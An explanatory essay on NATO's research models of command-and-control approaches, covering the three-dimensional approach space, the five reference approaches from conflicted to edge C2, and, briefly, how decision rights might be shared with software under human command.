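# NATO's C2 Approach Space and Maturity Model, and Whether They Can Measure the Authority of Machines

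## What command and control means and why NATO set out to classify it

Command and control, or C2, is the work of directing forces towards a mission and adjusting what they do as events unfold. It includes giving orders, tracking units, moving supplies and noticing when a plan has stopped working. Relief agencies and companies do much the same work under names like management or governance. Since 2003, a series of research groups at NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, has tried to classify the ways of doing C2. The groups call each way a C2 approach and describe it by who may make which decisions, who deals with whom and who has what information.

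*Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), NATO's current manual on running operations, defines command as the authority of a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is authority over some of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations outside the usual chain of command, together with responsibility for carrying out orders. Command and control (C2) covers commanders' authority, responsibilities and activities in directing and coordinating forces and in putting orders into effect. The definitions overlap, since the one for command already contains the word "control", but the explanatory text separates the two better. It associates command with creativity and will, and calls it an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" for which a person answers. Control is checking that an operation is heading the right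 way and correcting it in time, which a staff often does under the commander's guidelines.

Suppose a NATO task force has to keep a mountain road open for supply convoys. The commander exercises command when she decides that the road matters more than the nearby airfield, gives one battalion the northern stretch and another the southern, and accepts some risk of ambush to keep the trucks moving. Two days later a flood destroys a bridge. Her staff exercise control when they see the convoys backing up, reroute them and arrange for engineers to build a temporary one. The commander is responsible for control as well as command.

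### Decision rights

Who may order those engineers to move depends on who holds which decision rights. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a particular kind of question for an organisation or group, and a NATO force spreads such rights widely. Suppose the engineers belong to a brigade on loan from another nation. That nation keeps full command of its soldiers, including discipline and administration, and transfers a lesser authority to NATO. If it transfers what NATO calls operational command, the task force commander may reassign forces, so she can detach the engineer company and send it to the bridge herself. If it transfers only operational control, she may give the brigade a task but may not employ its parts separately, so she has to assign the bridge task to the brigade and let the brigade commander choose whom to send. The engineer captain probably decides how to build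 the span.

A single score from centralised to decentralised cannot describe that force well, because the rights differ from one question to the next. Some arrangements in NATO's doctrine do not fit on such a scale at all. A commander with "coordinating authority" can require other organisations to consult but cannot make them agree, and has to refer a lasting dispute to someone higher. Delegation is also hard to place, because a force can look decentralised for months while the superior who delegated the authority can still change the conditions or take it back at any time. The subordinate stays responsible for the task throughout.

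The first of the research groups, SAS-050, raised further difficulties in NATO's *Exploring New Command and Control Concepts and Capabilities* (2006). (SAS stands for the Studies, Analysis and Simulation panel, which sponsors the groups.) A force may run its logistics one way and its combat operations another. It may also change its approach over time. In a crisis, political leaders tend to keep tight control of decisions and set strict rules on the use of weapons, but many of those limits can disappear once war breaks out. The word "decentralised" also doesn't describe how much information commanders have. A battalion commander who has full authority to decide but doesn't know what lies beyond the next ridge has less freedom in practice than on the organisation chart.

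SAS-050 therefore looked at decision rights as people exercise them in practice, including through informal habits. Its members considered the decisions an actor makes outright, those it may make in some circumstances, and those it takes part in without dominating. They also considered who judges that a decision is needed, separately from who chooses among the options. In the road example, the staff officer who notices the queue of trucks and declares it a problem has already made part of the decision.

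### The case for networks, and its condition

The term "command and control" is newer than the practice. NATO's SAS-065 research group traced it to the military theorist Antoine-Henri de Jomini, who in 1838 used the command of armies and the "supreme control of operations" as a section heading in *The Art of War*. The term came into wide use only in the middle of the twentieth century. As headquarters adopted more electronics, the abbreviation grew from C2 to C3, then C3I, then C4I, to include communications, intelligence and computers. The SAS-065 researchers complained that engineers built the new systems mostly to carry information one way, up to a commander or staff whose decisions were the only ones anyone thought worth studying.

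In the 1990s American advocates of "network-centric warfare" proposed a chain of hypotheses that became the starting point for the NATO research. If a force has a robust network, its members will share information widely. If they also work on that information together, each will understand the situation better and their understandings will become more alike, which the researchers call shared awareness. If they also have a shared purpose, they will be able to self-synchronise, that is, fit their actions together without anyone directing them to. If they do, the force will get much better results and cope better when circumstances change. The whole chain holds only if the C2 approach changes along with the network.

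The flooded bridge shows why the condition matters. With a good network, the patrol that finds the damage marks it on a shared map. The convoy leader and the engineer captain both see the mark within a minute and can work out what to do. If the captain may send the engineers on her own judgement, they are on the road before headquarters has finished its meeting. If she has to wait for an order, everyone learns of the damage sooner, but the bridge is repaired no sooner. NATO's SAS-065 researchers thought that roughly this had happened in practice, with many organisations concentrating on the infrastructure and neglecting new ways of allocating decisions.

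When SAS-050 finished its work, NATO's researchers wrote that the links in the chain still needed empirical support from real operations, designed experiments or simulations. They also called their work on teams, which includes shared awareness and self-synchronisation, incomplete and relatively immature. A few years later SAS-065 sounded more confident and referred to accumulating evidence of the operational value of networked forces. But the source it cited for this was a 2001 US Defense Department report to Congress, which is older than SAS-050's admission that the evidence was missing. The chain is best read as a research programme, and the groups' later case studies and experiments as attempts to carry it out.

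A second pressure came from missions in which armed forces worked beside aid agencies, governments and private organisations that had their own chains of command and priorities, as in Bosnia and Kosovo and after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. SAS-065 calls such undertakings complex endeavours. Nobody commands the whole endeavour, so a definition that begins with a commander does not fit. The term "command and control" was also a problem because, according to NATO's researchers, many civilian partners take it to mean a rigid hierarchy in which information goes up and instructions come down. SAS-065 tried "focus and convergence" as a replacement but kept "C2" in its title.

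SAS-050 had already decided that the official definitions were no use for research. NATO's report called the American and NATO definitions of the time "politically rather than scientifically correct". Governments had negotiated them for legal and institutional purposes, so they recorded existing practice and assumed a hierarchy with one commander at the top. That is reasonable in a legal definition, but it is a poor basis for comparing hierarchy with the alternatives, because the definition excludes them.

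Two decades of work have not settled what command and control (C2) means. NATO's centre of expertise on C2, the C2COE, called the concept "somehow confusing and vague" in *Generating a Conceptual Framework on Command and Control* (2020). A study by the research institute RAND Europe for DCDC, the British defence ministry's concepts and doctrine centre, also found no straightforward definition, and treated C2 as a system made up of people, organisations and technology.

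### The five research groups

NATO working groups had already been studying C2 since 1991. They produced a code of best practice for assessing it and revised the code in 2002, and the last group recommended a follow-up. Five groups then worked on the ideas described here.

SAS-050 met from March 2003 to December 2005, with researchers from nine NATO nations, Australia and Sweden. Its task was to build a conceptual model that could represent unfamiliar kinds of C2 as well as the traditional kind. NATO's 2006 report contains the resulting catalogue of more than 300 variables and the three-dimensional C2 approach space, in which every C2 approach has a position.

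NATO chartered SAS-065 in 2006 to turn that model into a tool organisations could use to assess themselves. The group's maturity model, published in 2010, sets out five reference approaches and rates an organisation by which of them it can use and how well it chooses among them. The group applied the maturity model to cases ranging from an American brigade in Iraq to the response to Hurricane Katrina.

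SAS-085 studied agility, the ability to keep using a suitable approach as missions and circumstances change. The group combined case studies of past operations with simulation experiments. NATO's *SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility* also lists what the group would need to do to make its measurements more rigorous and more practical.

SAS-104 worked from 2014 to 2017 on putting these ideas into practice. Its report, *C2 Agility: Next Steps*, is listed in the International C2 Institute's *NATO Research Projects*, an online index of the series.

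SAS-143 turned to multi-domain operations, which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. In a set of conference slides, NATO's *Agile Multi-Domain C2* (2018), the group defined a "non-human intelligent collaborator" as, in essence, an artificial entity that decides and acts alongside humans towards a shared objective. It also asked how granting decision rights to such entities would affect C2. SAS-143 used "socio-technical organization" for one that gives significant decision rights to machines, and the term appears in the title of its last report, NATO C2COE's *Agile Multi-Domain C2 of Socio-Technical Organizations in Complex Endeavors*.

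David Alberts, then at the US Defense Department, chaired SAS-050 and SAS-065, and NATO's *Task Group SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility* lists him as chairman again. He also co-wrote *Network Centric Warfare*, the 1999 book that set out the theory behind the chain. His repeated role helps explain why the vocabulary stayed so consistent from one report to the next. It also means that a leading proponent of the theory led much of the effort to test it, which is a reason for some caution when the results support it.

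### Research reports and NATO doctrine

The SAS reports are research, and a member state does not adopt their categories by sending a scientist to the meetings. By contrast, the nations approved the 2025 operations manual, which is doctrine, in NATO's Military Committee and recorded their agreement in a formal standardisation document.

The manual nevertheless uses some of the researchers' language. Under the heading of C2 agility, NATO expects commanders to recognise when they need to change their C2 approach, and to prepare their forces for such changes through procedures, equipment, training and education. The same paragraph describes collaboration as ranging from "tightly constrained to unconstrained", the labels SAS-065 used for the two ends of one axis of its diagram. The manual borrows little else. Its lexicon has no entry for C2 approach, C2 agility or decision right, and its references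 include none of the SAS reports. It also advises commanders to decentralise decisions whenever possible, whereas the researchers insisted that no single approach is best for all situations.

NATO's doctrinal definition of C2 has moved away from the researchers' view. The definition that SAS-050 criticised in 2006 at least covered the functions of "commanders, staffs, and other command and control bodies". The one in the 2025 manual mentions only military commanders. Read strictly, it excludes both relief agencies and software.

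Software is nevertheless arriving in headquarters. In November 2025 NATO C2COE (2025) presented a study, written with the alliance's air power centre and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, on how humans and machines might share the work of C2 at the operational level. One arrangement it describes is human command with machine control, in which a person sets the task and the limits while software proposes or assigns the forces. If the mountain headquarters had such a program, the commander would rank the road above the airfield. The program would spot the broken bridge, pick the engineer company, reroute forty trucks and show her the result with a button for refusing it. By the doctrine's definitions, she would be exercising both command and control, and the program would be equipment. SAS-050's approach, which includes informal practice and the judgement that a decision is due, might give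 a different answer. Is the researchers' vocabulary adequate for describing who decides what when software assigns the forces under a human commander?

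## The three dimensions of the C2 approach space

SAS-050 drew the C2 approach space as a cube whose three dimensions are the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction and the distribution of information. The traditional military hierarchy is in one corner, and the "edge organisation" is in the opposite corner. In an edge organisation, roughly, anyone may make decisions, talk to anyone and see everything. In *SAS 143 Plenary*, the last of the five groups still used the same cube and said that its dimensions make observation and analysis easier. Whether they do depends on how precisely anyone can place an organisation on each dimension.

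### Who may decide

*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) gives the fullest definitions. Richard Hayes served under Alberts in both SAS-050 and SAS-065. The book defines a decision as a choice among alternatives, even if the choice is to do nothing or is made unknowingly. A decision right belongs to whoever others accept as authoritative on a particular topic in particular circumstances. That acceptance may rest on law, regulation, practice, role, merit or force of personality. For example, a regulation can give a colonel a decision right, while a sergeant can have one because everyone in her company has learned to follow her instructions about mines.

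NATO's SAS-050 group called one end of this dimension "unitary", meaning that a single actor holds all the rights, and the other "peer-to-peer", meaning that everyone has equal rights. Alberts and Hayes doubt that any large organisation reaches either end. Stalin's and Hitler's regimes are the usual examples of total centralisation, but neither man could have personally controlled everything all the time. At the other end, even democracies elect representatives to make most of their decisions. Some very small groups come close to peer-to-peer. A special forces team may plan a mission together, criticise the plan, and then distribute the tactical decisions across the whole team.

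To place an organisation on this dimension, an observer needs a list of decisions and, for each one, who settled it, who else could have, and who had to agree. The list should also include decisions that some people are not allowed to make, such as using special weapons without approval from a particular level. Alberts and Hayes suggest working through one "community of interest" at a time, meaning everyone who cares about a subject and can influence decisions on it. For example, an army might give forty people a say about fuel but only three a say about air strikes.

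### Who deals with whom

SAS-050's patterns of interaction run from fully hierarchical to fully distributed. Alberts and Hayes describe the hierarchical extreme as a system in which each actor can talk only to a superior and perhaps a subordinate, over a poor link. At the distributed extreme, a broadband network connects everyone to everyone else, and they collaborate continuously. Connecting everyone in a group of n people takes n(n − 1)/2 links, so ten people need 45 and a thousand need almost half a million. Alberts and Hayes call full connection impractical for a large force because its members would be overwhelmed by decisions about whom to answer and how much attention to pay.

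Later in the same chapter they therefore propose a different far end for the scale, a hybrid network of small groups whose members all talk to each other. These groups are joined into clusters, and a few very well-connected members link the clusters over long distances. "Unconstrained", the label that NATO's SAS-065 group later used, describes this far end better than "the greatest possible amount of talking" does. Anyone can reach anyone if the job requires it, just as the telephone network let any two subscribers speak without keeping a line open between every pair.

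The evidence for patterns of interaction is a record of messages, calls and meetings. NATO's SAS-050 researchers wanted to know how many people took part, how varied they were, what they exchanged, and how good and how continuous the contact was. A connection alone is weak evidence of good contact, because two headquarters with a perfect video link can still misunderstand each other if one uses "clear" for a road without mines and the other for a road without traffic. They may also be unwilling to cooperate, and Alberts and Hayes count willingness to cooperate as part of the pattern too.

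### Who knows what

In SAS-050, the distribution of information ranges from tight control to broad dissemination, in which every actor has access to every item. Alberts and Hayes compare tight control to an old company mainframe that held all the information, with a central authority deciding what each user could see. They include the quality of the information as well as its spread, and they use "information" broadly to cover understanding and knowledge.

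NATO's SAS-065 group instead measured how far each participant can get the information needed for the tasks at hand. A patrol that needs and has only a place and a time is fully informed by this standard and almost uninformed by SAS-050's. Alberts and Hayes make a similar point when they discuss the problems an organisation faces. A terrorist group can be well informed with very little information, while a coalition using sophisticated weapons against insurgents can have a great deal and still not enough. SAS-065's standard is probably more useful, because access to irrelevant information doesn't help a commander decide. It is also harder to apply, because an observer has to know both what each person needed and what they had at the moment of decision. An access log doesn't even show whether they read the document.

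None of the three dimensions can be observed directly. In *C2 Conceptual Reference Model Version 2.0*, SAS-065's revision of the earlier catalogue of variables, Eggenhofer-Rehart, Barath and colleagues treat them as composites that analysts have to assess through simpler, observable variables, such as how accurate and current the information is. They included tables for matching those variables to the five reference approaches but left the cells empty, explaining that the values still needed research.

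### One organisation or many

SAS-050's definitions suit a single organisation. SAS-065 wanted to describe a collective, which is the set of entities taking part in one operation, whether or not they work together. An entity is a participant with its own internal C2, such as a national contingent or a relief agency. SAS-065 kept the names of the three dimensions but changed what they refer to.

| Dimension | Within one organisation (SAS-050) | Across a collective (SAS-065) |
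|---|---|---|
| Allocation of decision rights | From one actor with all the rights to equal rights for all | From entities ceding no rights to the whole to ceding them broadly |
| Patterns of interaction | From fully hierarchical to fully distributed | From tightly constrained to unconstrained |
| Distribution of information | From tight control to access for everyone to everything | From nothing shared among the entities to broad sharing |

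The interaction and information dimensions keep most of their meaning after the change, except that contact and sharing inside an entity no longer count. If an army shared everything internally but told its partners nothing, the collective would score zero for information. The decision-rights dimension, however, changes meaning completely.

Suppose the NATO task force, a medical charity, the roads ministry and the local police all use the mountain road. At first each sends out its vehicles when it likes. After a week of jams on the narrow stretch, all four give a single traffic office the right to decide who drives when. Treated as one organisation, the four move to the unitary end of SAS-050's scale, because rights over the road that were widely spread are now in one place. SAS-065's scale has the same name, but the four move in the opposite direction on it, from ceding none of their rights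 over the road to ceding all of them.

The valley did not start at the peer-to-peer end, because peer-to-peer, as Alberts and Hayes define it, would also give each body a say in the others' trips. But it started far from unitary and finished at unitary.

The word "ceding" also leaves out who receives the rights. If the four bodies had set up a committee with equal votes instead of a traffic office, they would have given up just as much and scored the same on SAS-065's scale. On SAS-050's scale, however, the committee belongs near the opposite end from the office. A full description needs to include both how much the bodies gave up and who received it. NATO's SAS-065 researchers called their model "fractal", meaning that it has basically the same structure for a team, an organisation or a whole coalition. That seems fair for the links between participants, but it holds for decision rights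 only if the analyst says which scale is in use.

Later work conflated the two. *C2 Approaches* (Alberts, Bernier and colleagues, 2013) equates "de-conflicted" C2, in which partners divide up a problem to keep out of one another's way, with a traditional headquarters that has separate branches for intelligence, operations, supply and so on. The division of labour is similar, but the branches have a commander who can quickly redraw their boundaries, while the partners would have to negotiate.

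### Does the cube have distances?

SAS-050 drew the dimensions as perpendicular axes of a cube but warned that they are "far from independent". Who holds decision rights affects who talks to whom, because people seek out whoever can approve their requests. Rights and interactions together largely determine who knows what. Alberts and Hayes call the cube "something of a distortion" and offer a waterfall diagram that runs from decision rights through interactions to information.

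Some of the influence also runs back up. For example, when a unit runs into an ambush, the commander on the spot reacts without waiting for a new plan, then tells headquarters what she has done and asks for support. If her reaction went beyond her orders, she has changed the allocation of decision rights.

The cube is still useful when its dimensions depend on each other in this way, just as it makes sense to plot people by height and weight even though the two are correlated. Organisations will tend to cluster along the diagonal between the hierarchical corner and the edge corner, and positions far from it may not last. In the flooded bridge example, everyone could see the damage on the shared map, but the engineers had to wait for an order. That arrangement may not last because a captain in that position will be tempted to start driving without one.

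The overlap between the definitions is a worse problem. As Alberts and Hayes point out, choosing how information is distributed is itself a decision right. Sending a file is an interaction, and having the file is part of how information is distributed. If a commander lets her battalions open and share intelligence files as they see fit, that one order moves her force along all three dimensions, and anyone who measures how far the force has moved will count the order three times.

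Distances also require scales, and the 2006 cube had none. Alberts and colleagues acknowledge that its creators labelled the ends of each dimension but did not suggest how to measure anything in between. The choice of scale can change which organisations count as similar. Suppose force A scores 0.2 out of 1 on every dimension. Force B is identical except for a score of 0.6 on interactions, and force C is identical except for a score of 0.55 on decision rights. B is then 0.40 from A and C is 0.35 from A, so C is closer. Those scores assume a plain count of interactions. In one set of experiments, Alberts and colleagues used the square root of the count instead, which is defensible if the hundredth message matters less than the first. Taking the square root of the interaction scores here shrinks the distance between A and B to about 0.33, which makes B closer to A than C is.

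If one force is at least as far along as another on all three dimensions, and further along on at least one, it is closer to the edge corner on any scale that keeps the order. But if it is ahead on information and behind on decision rights, which force is closer depends on how the analyst weighs the two dimensions, because the cube doesn't include weights for them.

A force may work differently from one function to the next, so Alberts and Hayes would draw it as one or more regions instead of a single point. If a force runs a bombing campaign under tight control and a relief effort under loose control, the average of the two positions describes neither operation.

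### Intended and actual position

Like SAS-050, Alberts and Hayes want to identify an organisation's actual position, which can differ from the intended one because of tradition, culture and the level of training. NATO's SAS-065 group defined the allocation of decision rights as the rights that entities actually exercise. These can come from explicit laws, implicit practice or "emergent behaviour". For example, if the other drivers in the valley start waiting for the charity's dispatcher to tell them the road is safe, because she is usually right, she has acquired a decision right that nobody granted her and no document mentions.

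The researchers were not entirely consistent about this. A few pages later, SAS-065 explained the same dimension by the rights that entities have "explicitly ceded or transferred", which would exclude the dispatcher. NATO's SAS-050 group first described the interaction dimension by the interactions that are permitted, then defined it by those that actually occur. In both cases, the version based on behaviour fits the rest of the work better.

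Partners may agree to work closely together and then not do what the agreement requires. NATO's SAS-065 researchers called this "a failure to implement", and assumed it did not happen when they described the five approaches. But when they analysed laboratory experiments with groups set up as hierarchies or edge organisations, they cautioned that what the participants shared with one another determined which approach a group actually followed. Alberts and colleagues later tested the hypothesis that practice differs from plan, and found that the observed position of an approach shifted with circumstances and could overlap with its neighbour's. *Combining social network analysis and the NATO Approach Space to define agility* used network measures to plot the actual position of the organisation in a large command post exercise.

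Defining position by behaviour makes it harder to tell whether position affects performance. SAS-050 also listed the variables behind the three dimensions as controllable, meaning that an experimenter sets them at the start. A commander can set the rules on who may decide, but not who does decide. That depends partly on how the operation goes, and a group that is doing well may talk more simply because it has more to talk about. So if groups near the edge corner perform better, their actual position is weak evidence about the cause. The intended position is safer evidence because the experimenter chose it before the operation began. The actual position is still the right one for describing who ran the operation.

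### Three hard cases

NATO's SAS-065 group is inconsistent about whether an unused decision right counts. Suppose a task force commander may overrule the traffic office on any convoy but hasn't done so in three months. By the group's main definition, she doesn't hold a decision right because she hasn't exercised it. In one set of experiments, Alberts and colleagues scored the allocation of decision rights by counting the people who exercised them, which would also leave her out. Yet SAS-065 also wrote that in edge C2 the other entities keep their rights even when a few seem to be making the decisions.

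The definition in *Understanding Command and Control* works better here, because it depends on whether others accept her as having the last word. The office may quietly drop any plan she would dislike, in which case she influences every timetable even though she never changes one. Or the trucks may leave at five, the list may reach her at nine, and everyone may have forgotten that she can object. The records would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the schedulers which plans they dropped and why, or have her overrule a convoy and see whether it stops.

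Suppose the commander approves each day's timetable but sees only the departure times, while the office knows about the ice, the fuel and how much weight the temporary bridge can take. The cube represents this better than a single scale from centralised to decentralised, because it has separate axes for decision rights and information. But its coordinates describe the organisation as a whole. If one commander holds all the rights and all the information, both are concentrated. If the information moves to a clerk, both are still concentrated, so the organisation's position on SAS-050's scales doesn't change, even though the commander can no longer judge what she approves. Under SAS-065's standard, which is whether people have the information they need, the commander would fall short, but an average over hundreds of participants could easily hide this. To see the difference, we need a table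 with a row for each decision, showing who has the right to make it, who has the information it requires, and whether they are the same person.

The last case is a scout who finds three passable tracks but reports only one, because he thinks the others aren't worth the commander's time. She chooses the one he reported. SAS-050 allowed for people who take part in a decision without dominating it, but the scout has dominated this one. Alberts and Hayes's point that choosing what information goes to whom is a decision right fits the case better. In the older systems they call "information push", the sender decides what to share, with whom, in what form and how often. The scout has an ordinary right to decide what he reports, and by using it he has determined the route.

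Whether he also has a right over routes depends on the definition. He does under SAS-065's definition, because he exercised the right and it emerged from what he did. Alberts and Hayes's definition would exclude him, because nobody accepts him as an authority on routes or knows that he chose one. The second answer seems clearer, because it lets us say that he controlled the outcome without having any right to. We could not say this if the definition were based only on exercised rights. An observer could look for evidence by comparing his notebook with his report and asking the commander what she would have done if she had seen all three tracks.

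## The five approaches from conflicted to edge

The C2 approach space contains endless positions, too many for any planner to compare, so NATO's SAS-065 group picked out five regions and called them conflicted, de-conflicted, coordinated, collaborative and edge C2. They range from no collective C2 to self-organisation based on shared information. The names describe only how the entities deal with one another, and an entity's internal C2 may or may not suit that arrangement.

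In a hypothetical operation, Danish, Polish and Spanish forces fly drones over the same valley to find rocket launchers that a militia hides in barns and moves at night. The table below shows what the forces would cede, how they would deal with one another and what they would know under each approach. It follows the summary in NATO's maturity model, with the frequency of interaction added from elsewhere in the same chapter.

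| Approach | Decision rights ceded to the collective | Interactions among entities | Information each entity has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | None | None | Only its own |
| De-conflicted | Enough to set limits on one another | Very limited and sharply focused; episodic | Its own, plus the limits and boundaries |
| Coordinated | Those over the coordination process and the links between plans | Limited and focused; periodic | Also what concerns the coordinated areas or functions |
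| Collaborative | Those over the collaborative process and the shared plan | Broad and significant; continuous or nearly so | Also what concerns all the areas of collaboration |
| Edge | No explicit allocation; participants take up rights as the situation changes | Unlimited, as required; constantly changing | Access to everything available and relevant |

### Conflicted and de-conflicted C2

In conflicted C2 the collective has no objective. Each force directs its own drones and tells the others nothing. The Danes film a barn that the Poles filmed an hour earlier, while nobody films the southern end of the valley. On the second night a Spanish pilot sees an unknown aircraft ahead of her and abandons a flight she would have finished if she were alone in the valley. SAS-065 emphasised this kind of loss. Entities that ignore one another in the same space each have fewer options than they would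 alone, so they achieve less in total than they would separately.

SAS-065's members were inconsistent about whether conflicted C2 is ever acceptable. They wrote that it may be suitable when the entities are unlikely to get in one another's way, the harm would be small and anything better would take a lot of resources. Politics or lack of time may also leave no choice, as in the first stage of relief after a tsunami. But when they scored their case studies, they counted conflicted C2 as unsuccessful by definition. The first view is more sensible, since three drones over a very long valley will rarely meet. The case studies also can't provide evidence that conflicted C2 fails, because the members assumed that it does when they scored them.

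De-conflicted C2 aims only to stop the participants from harming one another's work. They divide the problem by area, function, level of command or time, and each keeps to its own part. Our three forces divide the valley by altitude. The Danes fly below 1,000 metres, the Poles between 1,000 and 2,000, and the Spaniards above that. They settle this in one meeting and afterwards speak only when a drone has to cross another force's band. They exchange altitudes and crossing times but not what their cameras have seen. Each force gives up only the right to fly at any height it likes.

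The arrangement works even among partners with very different equipment. SAS-065 expected partners using it to achieve close to the sum of what each could achieve alone, and recommended it for stable problems that can be divided into independent parts. It works less well when the boundaries no longer fit. On the fourth night, cloud settles at 900 metres and the Polish and Spanish cameras can't see the ground. The Danes still can, but they have only a few small drones, and the others can't descend until three headquarters have agreed on new bands. NATO's researchers described this kind of re-planning as generally cumbersome and slow. They also warned that the boundaries become targets. A militia that had worked out the bands would certainly move its launchers on cloudy nights.

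SAS-065 drew a break between conflicted and de-conflicted C2 because it saw a difference in kind, with no collective C2 in the first and some in the second. Its position on whether that difference extends to decision rights changed. An early draft, *Description of Maturity Levels for NNEC C2* (NNEC is NATO's programme for networking its forces), held that de-confliction requires no change in decision rights, because an entity that accepts a limit is simply making a decision it already had the authority to make. In the published model, SAS-065 reversed this and counted accepting the limit as ceding a right.

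The published version describes the valley better. On Monday the Polish commander could send a drone down to 500 metres on his own authority, and on Tuesday he needed Danish consent. He used an existing right to make the agreement, but he had one fewer right afterwards.

### Coordinated and collaborative C2

Under coordinated C2, the entities still make separate plans, but they link them so that one force's action helps another's. They seek support for one another's aims and share more information. They also begin to pool resources that none of them owns, such as access to a road or surveillance from a higher headquarters. In the valley, a high-flying Spanish drone scans the whole area at six every evening. If it sees a vehicle leave the old quarry, a Danish drone goes in for a close look, and a Polish one with an infrared camera follows the vehicle after dark. The three staffs meet every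 morning to compare what they have seen around the quarry, but they keep the rest of their footage private.

The collective now makes decisions about the links. The Spanish commander can still choose his pilots and plan his other flights, but he can't cancel the six o'clock scan on his own. If the scan is delayed by an hour, two other flights are delayed too. SAS-065 expected such links to help the partners achieve more together than they would separately, but also to make planning take longer. Coordination suits problems that partners can still divide but whose parts affect one another a little.

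Collaborative C2 replaces the linked plans with a single shared one. The entities negotiate a common intent, change who does what and pool some of their equipment. The three forces now have one plan for finding the launchers, in which Poland takes the nights because of its infrared cameras and Denmark lends it two drones. Spain may still watch the border road for its own purposes, as long as this doesn't take a drone away from the plan. The crews keep a voice channel open all night and see one another's video. The forces also depend on one another, because if the Poles don't fly, nobody watches the valley in the dark. NATO's researchers compared this pooling of risk to insurance.

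The forces cede a great deal of authority when they accept the shared plan, but the collective then returns some of it by giving each force the right to write its own supporting plan and adjust it with the others. When fog covers the northern end, a Polish crew can swap sectors with a Danish one without asking three headquarters. A superior commander may follow such exchanges and intervene only when one conflicts with wider aims, which SAS-065 called positive control. Planning may even be faster than under coordinated C2, because the staffs work in parallel from the same document.

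SAS-065 considered collaboration necessary when partners can't divide the problem cleanly. The militia might move empty trucks in the north to draw the drones away from a launcher in the south. What the Danes see at one end of the valley then affects where the Spaniards should look at the other, and no division by altitude or area can remove that dependence.

De-conflicted, coordinated and collaborative C2 differ only in degree, and the researchers separated them with dashed lines because they couldn't fix exact boundaries. Three forces with a dozen linked flights and a common map could reasonably be classed as either coordinated or collaborative. One practical difference is that coordinating partners can work from a fixed list of who needs to know what, while collaborating partners share by default and change the list as they go.

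### Edge C2

The objective of edge C2 is self-synchronisation. It requires easy access to information, continuous contact, a rich shared understanding of the situation and the widest possible distribution of decision rights. People group themselves around tasks, and the arrangements that emerge from each task replace formal coordination.

At ten past two in the morning, a Polish crew sees a launcher roll out of a barn. The nearest Danish and Spanish crews join in, and so does an analyst at the Spanish base who has studied this militia. The Danish pilot has the clearest view, so she starts telling the others where to fly. Two more crews move to cover the areas the group has left, though nobody has asked them to. When the launcher disappears into a tunnel, the group breaks up. Then a second launcher appears by the river, and another group forms around a Spanish pilot.

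NATO's researchers thought edge C2 suited fast-changing, uncertain and complex situations, where a plan may be useless by the next day. They expected it to produce the best shared understanding of the five approaches. They didn't conclude that everyone should always use it, because building the network, training people and establishing trust all take resources. Altitude bands and a telephone might be enough if the launchers never moved.

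The second break in the model, between collaborative and edge C2, is in how participants get their decision rights. Under the shared plan, the three forces have negotiated who may direct which drone, so a staff officer could write the list down at midnight. Nobody can write that list in advance under edge C2, because the allocation emerges during the night from what the crews see and tell one another.

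The cube doesn't show the final step to edge C2 well. Edge C2 is at the far end of the cube's axis for decision rights, but the forces may already have ceded nearly as many of those rights under the shared plan. In the final step, they stop settling beforehand who will decide, which is a different kind of change from ceding more rights.

It also explains why edge C2 can look like a hierarchy from outside. A visitor who walks in at a quarter past two finds a Danish pilot giving directions and everyone else following them. The message log shows her at the centre of the traffic, as it would if she were their commander. NATO's researchers recognised that an edge collective may look and behave as if it were using another approach, because different causes can produce the same pattern.

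The others follow the pilot because they see the same video and agree that she is best placed, whereas in a hierarchy they would have to follow her. They keep their own right to decide. If the Spanish pilot spots another launcher, he can leave without asking, and somebody else may soon follow him. The visitor could see this difference by staying until the situation changes, but not by observing a single moment. Even then, the arrangement may not last, because a pilot who leads every night for a month may become a commander by habit, much as the charity's dispatcher did on the mountain road.

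### When one collective uses several approaches

So far the three forces have moved through the approaches together. In real operations, different relationships can follow different approaches at the same time, as SAS-065 found in its case studies. In KFOR, NATO's force in Kosovo, the analysts rated the relationship with the United Nations as collaborative and air operations as mainly coordinated. They rated dealings among the brigades as de-conflicted, and relations between the aid organisations and everyone else as conflicted.

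The response to the 2004 tsunami was just as mixed. For search and rescue in Indonesia, the analysts scored the country's military as coordinated, the local authorities in Aceh, who traditionally settled matters face to face, as collaborative, and other civil authorities and aid groups as conflicted. For the relief phase that followed, they couldn't find one typical approach, so they recorded one for the military side and another for the civilian side.

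One could reasonably object that such a collective has no position in the cube. Davis and Huber addressed this problem in *Heterogeneous C2*, a paper for SAS-085. Reiner Huber had co-chaired SAS-065, so he was partly revising his own group's work. They wrote that the maturity model began with the aim of a uniform NATO approach that would eventually reach edge C2, arguably a "one size fits all" ideal. They also noted that a collective can mix approaches in at least five ways. It may use different ones for different groups of partners, functions, phases or places, and it may stand at different levels on the three dimensions.

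Davis and Huber also asked when a mixture is a shortcoming and when it is the right answer. If the partners share objectives, trust one another and have similar capabilities, a common approach is a sensible goal, even if it takes time to reach. A mixture is best if they have little trust or few shared objectives, however similar their equipment, or if they have partial trust and widely different capabilities.

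Suppose the local army joins the three forces in the valley. Some of its officers have relatives in the militia, so the Danes, Poles and Spaniards may sensibly use edge C2 among themselves and tell the local army only which altitudes to avoid. Of the six pairs of forces, three are then edge and three are de-conflicted. On a scale from one (conflicted) to five (edge), the average is 3.5, halfway between coordinated and collaborative C2, although no pair works that way.

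Davis and Huber answer the objection by keeping the five names but applying them to parts of the operation. An analyst can report a range, as SAS-065 did, or draw a chart with a separate line for each relationship. They advised against a single overall score where it can be avoided. To show why, they evaluated one mixture of approaches in four invented scenarios. The overall result varied substantially with whether NATO dominated the operation or supported an ally, even though each pair of partners worked together in the same way throughout.

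This answers the objection fairly well, but it gives the analyst a good deal of discretion in deciding where one part of an operation ends and the next begins. If the parts are small enough, almost any operation will look tidy. It also leaves open how the parts affect one another. A Danish pilot who is working at the edge with the Poles may have to leave information out of a call to the local army, and may lose time working out what she can say. Later work treats this as a central problem. Alberts and Conley (2015), in *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy*, a set of slides for a Pentagon advisory study, drew a collective containing a classic hierarchy, a collaborative group and an edge group, and asked what happens to the whole when one member cedes no decision rights. According to NATO C2COE, the last report from SAS-143 is about "harmonization arrangements" among disparate entities.

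### Approaches off the diagonal

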